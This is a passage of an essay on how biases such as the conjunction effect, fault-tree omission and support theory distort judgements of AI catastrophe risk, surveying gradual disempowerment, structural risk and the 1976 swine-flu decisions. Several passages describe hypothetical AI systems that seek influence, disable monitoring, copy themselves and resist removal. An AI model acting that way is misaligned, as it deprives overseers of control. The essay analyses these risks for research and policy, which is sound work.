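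How easily people recall examples can also affect their judgement more than how many they recall. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) asked some people to recall 4 childhood events and others to recall 12. The second group remembered more events but found the task hard, and they were more likely to conclude that they had forgotten large parts of their childhood. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined many experiments on ease of recall and found a medium-sized effect on judgement, which shrank by up to a third once they corrected for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results). People asked at a workshop for a dozen ways AI could cause a disaster might therefore end up less worried than people asked for three, if they struggle to finish the list.

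### Why detailed stories seem likely

A story can't be more likely than any part of it. If A is a Russian invasion of Poland and B is a break in relations between Washington and Moscow, then

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

because every future that contains both events also contains B. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professionals respect this rule. Their participants were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the average answer was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations, and the average was 0.47 per cent. A sample of 245 students showed a smaller effect. They gave 2.2 per cent to a flood somewhere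 in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and 3.1 per cent to such a flood following an earthquake in California.

An added detail can produce this mistake, called the conjunction effect, by supplying a cause. In another experiment, 58 per cent of students thought a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29 per cent made the equivalent mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that in such cases people start by judging how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, which is easier, and don't adjust enough for the chance that the cause never occurs.

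An added detail can make a scenario seem more likely even when it isn't a cause. Participants who read about a policeman prone to violence ranked it more likely that he was involved in the heroin trade and had recently assaulted a suspect than that he was involved in the heroin trade. The assault fits the description of the man but doesn't explain the drug dealing.

People also seem willing to pay more for insurance when it describes the risk in more detail. Johnson, Hershey, Meszaros and Kunreuther (1993) asked people what they would pay for $100,000 of flight insurance. On average, they offered about $14 for a policy that covered only death from terrorism and about $12 for one that covered death for any reason. Terrorism is an unusually frightening way to die, so some of the extra money may have been for peace of mind. But that doesn't explain as well why people offered about $47 for hospital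 insurance that covered "any disease or accident" and about $42 for insurance that covered a hospital stay for any reason.

Gigerenzer (1991) objects that most such "errors" do not violate probability theory. If probabilities are frequencies in a long series, a single event such as a diplomatic crisis has no probability, so nobody can misjudge it. The wording of the question does matter. Tversky and Kahneman found that 65 per cent of students broke the rule when they estimated percentages of men with heart attacks, but only about a quarter did when they estimated how many men out of 100. But the effect still appeared in bets on the roll of a die, where the rule holds on any view of probability. The objection is also little reassurance about AI, because nobody can count catastrophes among 100 similar worlds, so debates about AI risk have to use the kind of question on which people do worst.

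The forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. People usually meet AI scenarios in the same way, one at a time. Suppose an essay describes a model that persuades an engineer to switch off its monitoring, copies itself to a rented data centre, earns money, buys access to a power company and blacks out a country. Each step might have a probability of 0.8 if the previous ones have happened, so the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, even though every step seems likely. Suppose a blackout could also happen in 50 unrelated ways, each with a probability of only 0.01. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities by constructing scenarios will favour the chain of likely steps over an outcome with many unlikely causes. The 50 ways don't form a story,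 and most would probably never appear in an essay.

### Does vividness itself make a difference?

The details in the stories about Poland and California included causes as well as images, so those results do not show the effect of images alone. Vivid information is usually defined as concrete, emotionally interesting and close to the reader in time or place. Experimenters vary vividness by, for example, adding a photograph to a text or replacing a statistic with one person's story.

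When Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on vividness in 1982, they concluded that its effect was "weak if existent at all". Later researchers suggested that the effect was an illusion, after finding that people rated vivid messages as more persuasive but did not change their own attitudes any more than people who had read dull ones. *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1986) observes that vividness often has no effect, and that it can make people's opinions either more favourable or less.

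Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, give a more positive answer. They combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39, which are small to medium effects. They left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without the figures needed to calculate its size, so the true averages may be lower. Their measures also concern persuasion, such as whether people approve of a product or intend to stop smoking, and someone can be persuaded to act against a danger without thinking it more probable.

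Trying to picture something can even make it seem less likely, if it is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini, Schwartzman and Reynolds (1985) told students about a made-up disease. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who also tried to imagine catching it thought they were more likely to get it when the symptoms were easy to imagine, and less likely when they were hard to imagine.

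This result may be the most relevant to the comparisons with bombs, viruses and power grids. Most people can picture an explosion or a full hospital ward more easily than thousands of software agents that each respond sensibly to the others and together ruin a market. If the students are typical, asking an audience to imagine such a market might make the danger seem more remote. A case the audience already knows, such as the flash crash of 2010, would be a safer way to introduce it.

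### The car that would not start

Most of the evidence on how people judge unnamed possibilities comes from an experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. The one in the experiment showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief by vandals or thieves) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants were told that the named branches probably did not cover everything, and then divided 100 failures among the seven branches.

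A group of 93 students saw the whole tree. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three branches removed. Leaving dead batteries out of a diagram does not make them rarer, so these two groups should have counted all the failures from the missing branches under "all other problems". They assigned most of them to the remaining branches instead.

| Participants | Branches removed | "Other" should have received | "Other" received | Share of the missing failures that moved to "other" |
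|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved 41 per cent of the missing failures to the right place, compared with 16 per cent for the students who saw the same tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That is a little harsh, but the mechanics still missed more than half. The groups of 13 and 16 mechanics were too small to show how much their experience helped.

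Nothing in the diagram was vivid, yet people neglected the ignition system when the diagram left it out, because nothing reminded them of it. So a scenario does not have to be dramatic to make people underestimate others. A sober table of AI dangers could have the same effect if it lists four and puts the rest under "other".

The numbers had to add up to 100, so whatever "other" lost had to go to a named branch. The experiment therefore can't show whether people came to think batteries caused more trouble or just forgot about ignition. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree gave a lower overall chance that the car would fail, which suggests they forgot the causes that were left out. If the same happens with AI, someone who hears only about a takeover by a superintelligent system could overestimate the chance of that scenario and still underestimate the total danger.

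Psychologists disagree about what causes the effect. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate three explanations. The availability explanation is that people don't think of the missing causes. The ambiguity explanation is that they do think of them but assign them to a remaining branch, such as by counting a faulty ignition wire as a battery problem. The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. That trust would be reasonable, since diagrams by competent engineers usually do include the main causes. Trusting a list of AI dangers in this way would be riskier, because nobody has decades of breakdowns to compile it from.

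### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a mathematical account of such results. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description means splitting it into named parts. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, the theory assumes that

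s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The left-hand part of this formula means that naming the components of A can raise the support for it, because the names remind people of things that the general description did not. The right-hand part means that the total may be higher still when people judge each component separately. For example, Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58 per cent. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes one by one, the answers added up to 73 per cent.

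Suppose someone assumes that AI will cause a catastrophe and wonders what kind it will be. They name one scenario, a takeover by a self-improving system, and put everything else in a residual category called "some other way". If the takeover has a support of 6 and the residual category has 4, the judged probability of a takeover is 6/(6 + 4), or 60 per cent. A colleague then unpacks the residual category into specific scenarios.

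| Description | Support when the rest is one category | Support when the rest is unpacked |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a self-improving system | 6 | 6 |
| Some other way | 4 | – |
| Terrorists use AI to make a pathogen | – | 3 |
| Automated markets and power grids fail in a cascade | – | 2 |
| The same flaw affects thousands of hospitals | – | 2 |
| Any other way | – | 2 |
| Judged probability of a takeover | 6/10 = 60% | 6/15 = 40% |

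The probability of a takeover has fallen by a third, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The estimate depends considerably on how the person writing the list divides the possibilities, so including more of them does not in itself make 40 per cent the better figure. Someone who is mainly worried about a takeover can unpack that too. If they split it into a system that copies itself, one that gains money and influence, and one that a government puts in charge of its weapons, with supports of 4, 3 and 3, the probability rises to 10/(10 + 9), or about 53 per cent.

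Unpacking a category can also make estimates less accurate. More than nine deaths in ten have natural causes, so the students who saw a list of natural causes and estimated 73 per cent were closer than those who saw no list and estimated 58. Fewer than one death in ten is unnatural, yet when Tversky and Koehler listed unnatural causes, the estimate rose from 32 per cent to 53. A longer list helps people who had forgotten something important, but it misleads them if they had already allowed for it.

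Naming examples can also lower the total estimate, which the original theory does not allow. Sloman and colleagues (2004) asked people how likely it was that a death was due to disease, and the average answer was about 55 per cent. When the question mentioned "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease", the average fell to about 40 per cent. These atypical causes of death seem to have drawn people's attention away from heart disease and cancer. Naming typical causes did not lower the estimate. So a report that explains "AI accidents" as "a robot vacuum cleaner that starts a fire, a tractor that leaves its field, or any other accident" might make accidents seem less likely than if it had given no examples.

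### When a remembered case changes the advice

An analogy might also influence what people want to do, even if it doesn't change their estimates. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, tested this with students of international conflict. The students read about a crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small democratic neighbour, and recommended what the United States should do.

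Gilovich described the same crisis to every student but varied details that should not have mattered. One version contained reminders of the 1930s, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler at Munich. Its refugees fled in boxcars, and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. The other contained reminders of Vietnam. Its refugees fled in small boats, and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American Secretary of State during much of that war. Students who read the Munich version recommended more forceful intervention. Yet the two groups gave much the same answers when asked how similar the crisis was to each historical case. The reminders seem to have affected their advice without their noticing.

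A journalist's choice of words could have a similar effect. Saying that an AI agent "escaped" from a test recalls a laboratory leak, while saying that a service suffered an "outage" recalls a power cut. A reader might favour containment after the first and backups after the second, without considering whether AI resembles a virus or a grid.

Gilovich's 1981 paper alone is weak evidence for a claim about AI policy, and attempts to repeat similar work have had mixed results. The most similar experiment is the one Maas cites, which described crime as a "beast" or a "virus". Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran follow-up experiments and found no general effect of the metaphor. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, who ran the original experiment, later reported new experiments in which the effect reappeared. If the effect exists, it is probably small and sensitive to the wording.

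Most analogies for AI are also explicit, unlike Gilovich's reminders. When Dan Hendrycks compares AI with the atomic bomb, his readers know he is making a comparison and can object to it, so it is easier to resist than the name of a lecture hall. But the comparison comes with an argument, and readers encounter it many times, which could make it more influential than a single hint.

A remembered case may also limit what people prepare for. The geographer Robert Kates studied people who lived and worked on American flood plains in the early 1960s. He found that they tended not to worry about losses larger than those from floods they had recently experienced, and that they had trouble imagining a flood that had never happened. This was a field observation, not an experiment, but it is closer to the worry about historical comparisons than the laboratory studies are. A government that thinks of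 COVID-19 as the standard disaster may prepare quite well for something that spreads at that speed, but not at all for something that spreads in 24 seconds.

### How far do these results apply to experts on AI risk?

Most of the participants in these experiments were students who spent a few minutes on a question they had never considered. People who study AI risk have thought about it for years, read each other's objections and often write down their reasoning. A missing line in a diagram would probably affect them less than it affected people who knew little about car engines.

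But expertise gives only limited protection. The forecasters in Istanbul made predictions for a living, and the mechanics repaired cars. Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) found a similar effect among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain and asked how likely various diagnoses were. Some of the doctors saw two diagnoses and "none of the above", to which they gave 50 per cent on average. For the others, the researchers split "none of the above" into three more diagnoses and a new "none of the above". These doctors gave the four entries a combined 69 per cent on average.

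Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that considering many scenarios can lead people to assign them too much probability in total. He asked specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. As they considered more branches, they found more of them plausible, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. Experts who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory were more susceptible, although this approach usually made them better forecasters.

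Mechanics and doctors find out whether they were right. A mechanic who blames the battery learns within minutes if the fault was in the ignition. Nobody who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe gets such feedback, so there is no strong reason to expect AI experts to do better than the mechanics. AI experts may also have chosen their field because one scenario impressed them, though this is a guess. After ten years of studying systems that deceive their developers, a researcher can probably recall examples of deception more easily than examples of markets going wrong. An economist who studies markets would have the opposite bias.

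The experiments also do not show which scenarios AI experts misjudge. Fischhoff and colleagues could calculate that "other" should have received 46.8 per cent because they had a comparison group that saw the full diagram. No full diagram exists for AI. If experts gave a takeover 60 per cent before reading a list of scenarios and 40 per cent afterwards, that would show that their judgement depended on the description, but not which figure was closer to the truth.

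Engineers' past mistakes are a better clue to what tends to be missing. Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which technical experts had overlooked a way that disaster could happen. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, planners had not allowed for operators repeatedly misdiagnosing the problem. People had long known that coal mining caused accidents, but were slow to discover that burning coal also caused acid rain, whose damage built up gradually. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together.

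## Which AI failure modes do the three comparisons leave out?

People recognised acid rain late partly because it did not look like an accident. A coal mine explosion happens on a particular day, kills a countable number of people, and strikes everyone as bad. Acid rain had no clear start date, and it often damaged lakes hundreds of kilometres from the chimneys that caused it.

Nuclear attacks, pandemics and blackouts can be dated, do visible damage and are generally agreed to be bad. Someone who thinks about AI mainly through these comparisons may expect its failures to share all three features. Researchers have described several AI failures that lack at least one of them.

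| What goes wrong | Date | Visible damage | Agreement that it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small harms weaken society until one shock brings it down | Only for the final shock | Each harm is visible, but the growing weakness is not | Mostly |
| Companies and governments stop needing people | None | Little at first, because the economy grows | No, since many people get richer |
| AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure | None | Little, because the measurements improve | No |
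| A small group gains control by legal steps | Many minor ones | Partly | No, since the group has supporters |
| Competition rewards dangerous choices | Only if a disaster follows | None until then | No, since each choice looks sensible |

### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which is one that kills all of humanity or leaves it in a decline from which it can't recover. The decisive risk is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The accumulative risk is that smaller disruptions build up and make society less able to recover, until some event triggers a collapse.

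Her example takes place in 2040. AI-written propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance has eroded trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, riots follow, and governments busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

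The final disaster therefore starts with a blackout, as the grid comparison would suggest, but how the attackers got into the grid doesn't explain why society failed to recover. In a simple model with invented numbers, the average number of shocks larger than x in a year is 1/x, a power law like the one for blackouts. A society that can survive any shock up to size 100 meets one it can't survive about once a century. If accumulated harms lower that limit to 20, it meets one about every 20 years, although the shocks are no larger than before.

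Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread across the world, but not that the damage would be permanent. World economic output was back above its 2019 level in 2021. Her argument is more convincing for a very large disaster than for an irreversible one, and she allows for this weaker reading.

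Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real, so a model that includes it is more useful than a simple story about one machine. She recommends central control for decisive risks, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. A government that planned only from nuclear history would probably set up just the central control. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still don't know which signals show that a threshold is near, so for now the bodies in the network would not know exactly what to look for.

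### Institutions that stop depending on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a failure that needs no triggering event. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people's work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. A company that makes coffee makers needs workers to build them and customers with wages to buy them.

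If AI systems do work more cheaply than people, companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. Workers receive a smaller share of the economy's income, so their preferences have less influence on what companies produce. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

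Economic growth could hide the change. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 500 while labour's share of income falls from 60 per cent to 15. Total wages still rise from 60 to 75, so workers can buy more than before. Kulveit and colleagues call this combination of higher wages and a smaller share "relative disempowerment". In a more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities, even in a rich economy.

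Countries that live off oil partly test whether a government will keep serving people it doesn't need, because their governments also get money without needing much of their citizens' labour. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This evidence suggests that a government can keep serving such people, at least if its institutions were strong beforehand. But even an oil state needs human police officers and civil servants, and the state that Kulveit and colleagues describe might not need them.

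Slow harms can leave governments time to correct them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the example of chemicals used in refrigerators, which researchers proposed in 1974 might be destroying the ozone layer. The damage was invisible and had no single date, yet governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out. However, scientists could measure the ozone, and countries gave up little because manufacturers could sell substitutes. A country that kept AI out of its companies and ministries might give up a great deal.

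Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist to lose ground to those who don't. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, gave a related answer on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then there would be no other way to get it done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to replace them. Both answers help explain why a late correction might fail, but they apply less to an early one, made while people still have wages, votes and the ability to strike.

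Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios in both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit contain only feedback that makes the risks worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider people using the state to protect themselves, though they focus more on why this could fail than on how it could succeed. Trade unions, courts and angry voters have changed the course of other technologies, so a forecast that leaves them out probably makes the decline look too smooth.

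Opposition could also cause harm. Jedlička points out that a rumour about a healthy bank can bring it down by making customers withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation that AI will soon take everyone's jobs could lead to serious conflict before any AI system can take them. The three comparisons leave out this possibility too, because a uranium nucleus, a virus and a power line do not react to forecasts.

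### Goals that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes an earlier version of this slow loss of control. It begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that people care about. For example, developers can train an AI system to reduce the number of reported crimes by rewarding whatever lowers the count, but they can't easily train it to make a city safer in every way that matters to residents.

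Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report them all. An AI system prevents 50 of them, but also makes the reporting form so tedious that 250 victims give up. Reports fall by 30 per cent, but burglaries fall by only 5 per cent. People can correct this when they notice it. Christiano worries that AI systems would find subtler methods in thousands of institutions at once, and that the corrections would eventually become too complicated for people to work out. He expected people to get richer for a while, so they might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

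The second half of *What failure looks like* describes a failure much closer to a blackout. Some AI systems learn to seek influence, and they behave well because that is the best way to get it. During a war or a natural disaster, a few automated systems fail, the disturbance makes others fail, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. The destruction would be obvious, but unlike an ordinary blackout, it would leave people with AI systems they could not get rid of.

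In the comments, Carl Shulman doubted that the slow half would last. He wrote that if people still have AI systems that mostly do what they want, they will use them to fix problems such as websites that manipulate users into clicking, and if they have lost the power to do this, they will soon lose almost all control. Christiano conceded that the slow period might look short to an onlooker, perhaps about a year. He had focused on it because he thought it contained the last chance to act. The disagreement matters for the claim that slow harms leave time to act, because a harm without a clear date can still be over quickly.

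Shulman also thought that the essay's gentle wording misled readers. A Vox journalist had taken it to mean that machines would make people irrelevant without seizing military power, but the second half of Christiano's essay included machines controlling the armed forces. Christiano agreed that he had not communicated the end state well. Violent imagery can also mislead, by hiding outcomes that look mild.

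Another commenter, Wei Dai, worried that readers would remember this one story and think it was the main danger. Dai listed other dangers that it did not cover well, such as AI-powered persuasion that leaves everyone "effectively insane", or groups that settle space and each build a terrible society that they believe is a utopia. Replacing the nuclear weapons comparison with Christiano's story would still leave out failure modes if people then remembered only that story.

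### Power gained by legal steps

Christiano briefly mentions that AI systems seeking influence might take over by legal means. People could also use AI to take over. A president who wants to ignore the courts or stay in office after losing an election needs help from thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems that follow every order do these jobs, refusal becomes less of an obstacle.

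A government could use AI to concentrate power without breaking the law at any step. A parliament might pay for AI systems in the tax office one year and in the border police the next, because they are cheaper and make fewer mistakes than human staff. It might then pass an emergency law that lets the president direct them all. Many voters could welcome each change. The nuclear comparison leaves out this danger because it directs attention to rival states and terrorists, not to a government legally entitled to buy the technology.

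One objection is that voters can use the law to reverse what a government did by law, and Poland offers some support for this. From 2015 its governing party, Law and Justice, changed how judges were appointed in ways that critics said ended their independence. The party lost its majority in the October 2023 election and gave up power. Reversing the changes proved harder, because a president allied with the party could veto new laws and the judges the party had appointed kept their posts. The voters' success depended on people throughout the state who counted the ballots honestly and accepted the result. No country has handed over its whole administration and police to AI systems, so nobody has tested whether an election would still be enough.

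### Incentives that lead to harm

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an essay for the website Lawfare, that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents overlooks what they called structural risk, in which a technology changes people's situation so that ordinary, sensible decisions lead to harm. One of their examples is the European railways before the First World War, which worked as intended and were not misused. Some historians think that rigid railway timetables for moving troops made it harder for leaders to step back from war in 1914.

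AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on submarines that an enemy can't find. Suppose a state uses AI to analyse ocean data and gets much better at locating them. Even if the system works properly and the state has no plan to attack, its rival now fears losing its submarines in a surprise attack, so it has more reason to fire first in a crisis. Neither testing the system for errors nor checking who had access to it would reveal this danger.

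The category may be too broad, because incentives contribute to almost every harm and somebody always makes the final decision. One test is whether replacing that person would have prevented the harm. If every company that tests its AI models for six months loses its customers to companies that test for one, firing a careless manager will change little, and a rule that binds all the companies could be much more effective. By contrast, other utilities faced pressures similar to FirstEnergy's and still trimmed their trees, so blaming the structure for FirstEnergy's failure to trim its own would mostly excuse the company.

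### Do people neglect these failures?

AI developers seem to test mainly for sudden dangers. Chin describes six kinds of catastrophic risk from AI and notes that leading developers' tests are typically based on three of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and sudden loss of control. The other three are gradual loss of control, environmental damage and international conflict. This is partly because a company can test whether its model can break into a computer, but no test of a single model can show whether governments still depend on their citizens. Chin adds that customers want models that are good at many kinds of work, which is the ability that leads to gradual loss of control.

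Researchers' beliefs appear to have been less one-sided than the tests. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause.

| Scenario | Median probability |
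|---|---|
| One hostile superintelligent system takes over | Between 10% and 12.5% for each of these five |
| AI systems that seek influence fail together (Christiano's second half) | |
| AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure (Christiano's first half) | |
| A war that AI made possible or worse | |
| Deliberate misuse outside such a war | |
| Other scenarios | 20% |

The residual category therefore received the highest median, at 20 per cent. That could still be too low, since nobody knows the right figure for AI and the students and mechanics who saw a shortened fault tree gave "other" far too low a probability. The researchers also disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one of them gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

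Clarke and his colleagues concluded that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although the researchers they surveyed did not consider it more likely. Since entering the field, 69 per cent of those researchers had lowered their estimate of its likelihood. Most of the "other" scenarios they described had never appeared in public. These results are now historical, because the survey took place before ChatGPT and before Kasirzadeh and Kulveit published their scenarios.

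Later surveys don't replace it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey, asked about eleven worrying scenarios and found that more than half of respondents considered most of them substantially or extremely concerning. People can be extremely concerned about all eleven, so this doesn't show which scenario they think is most likely. Severin Field's 2025 survey asked 111 AI experts why they disagree about catastrophic risk and how well they knew the main arguments, but it didn't ask them to divide the probability among scenarios either.

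The best evidence about the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, their three online experiments presented the risks of AI in different ways to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms. In every case, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophes.

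The experiments are strong evidence against the claim that a frightening headline makes the average reader forget about bias. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats claims of distraction as generally false, which the experiments can't establish. Readers can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a ministry that hires ten people to study pathogens can't hire the same ten to study labour markets. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

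Hoes and Gilardi also asked about harms that most people have heard of. Bias, misinformation and job losses are regularly in the news, unlike gradual disempowerment. Naming a harm in a questionnaire also reminds people of it, whereas the shortened fault trees gave no reminder of the causes they left out. To test whether people overlook dangers that nobody has named, researchers would have to ask participants to list the dangers of AI themselves, after some of them had read about a takeover.

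Vivid warnings may not be the best way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when messages deal with nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damaged mental health. They argue that communication about extinction has not led to sustained public action. They studied how to mobilise people, so their findings provide little evidence about what experts and governments overlook.

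### Comparisons that hide sudden catastrophe

People can make the opposite mistake by comparing AI only with technologies that changed the world slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which they expect to take decades. Factories needed about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have time to adapt. They favour measures that help society withstand many kinds of harm, and regard a takeover by a superintelligent system as too speculative to justify drastic restrictions.

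The inference from electricity works for harms that spread through adoption, such as job losses, but not for harms that need only one user or one mistake. A terrorist could use AI to help make a pathogen before hospitals have reorganised to use the technology, and the AI agents that acted against outsiders during AISI's test in July 2026 did so from a research system. Narayanan and Kapoor do discuss misuse and accidents, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease would help in both cases. But someone who remembers only the comparison with electricity could conclude that every danger from AI will arrive slowly.

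Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, tries to avoid this by using several comparisons: nuclear technology for irreversible risks, the Industrial Revolution for changes in work, and earlier computing for what stays the same. He finds no past event that societies failed to absorb into new institutions, and his examples include the Black Death and nuclear weapons. This offers limited reassurance because a society can absorb an event and still suffer enormously, as Europe did when the Black Death killed at least a third of its population. People can also only study disasters that someone survived, so the historical record would look much the same whether or not a technology could end humanity.

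Makrehchi accepts that AI could be manageable in most respects and still carry a small risk of something far worse. He proposes signs that the comparison with ordinary technologies is failing, such as AI systems improving their own training without human oversight, or harm growing faster than regulators can respond. People could watch both trends over months or years, but neither would necessarily appear before a single engineered pathogen escaped.

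## Have historical comparisons misled planners before?

Planners in four earlier cases had prepared with one kind of disaster in mind, as had the engineers whose safeguards could not stop Spain's 2025 blackout. In the first case, the planners overreacted to something that resembled that disaster, and in the other three they prepared too little for something different.

### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died after an overnight hike while ill. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three other recruits had caught a flu virus that normally infects pigs. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, many of them young adults. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstruct the government's decisions from files and interviews, and memories of 1918 come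 up throughout. When senior staff at the health department first met to discuss the virus, they ended up trading stories about 1918. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had grown up hearing his father's accounts of the pandemic. David Mathews, who headed the department, gave President Gerald Ford a new book about it.

Officials inferred that a pandemic might arrive by the next winter and might be as deadly as the one in 1918, and that the government should therefore vaccinate everyone first. The experts who met at the CDC on 10 March were less sure. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody gave a figure aloud. They did not expect an exact repeat of 1918 either, because antibiotics could now treat the pneumonia that had killed many of the victims. Another 1918 would require a virus that was both widespread and severe. If the two were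 independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 2,500 at 2 per cent each, and 1 in 25 even at 20 per cent each.

Officials left out these doubts as they passed the news to their superiors. On 13 March the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memorandum that described widespread swine flu as "a strong possibility". Two days later Mathews told the budget director of projections that "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976", although nobody had found it spreading between people outside Fort Dix.

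The officials neglected the option of making the vaccine and then waiting. At the meeting on 10 March, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. He got no answer. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs and had to order them within about two weeks, but nobody needed to decide on injections that soon. Sencer's memorandum put both decisions under the same deadline. His staff argued against storage because a vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread flu across the country in that time. That was a serious argument, but it doesn't explain why the officials set no condition for calling off the injections if the virus failed to reappear. They also gave little thought to side-effects and legal claims, which would matter most if there was no pandemic, the outcome that nearly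 all of them thought more likely.

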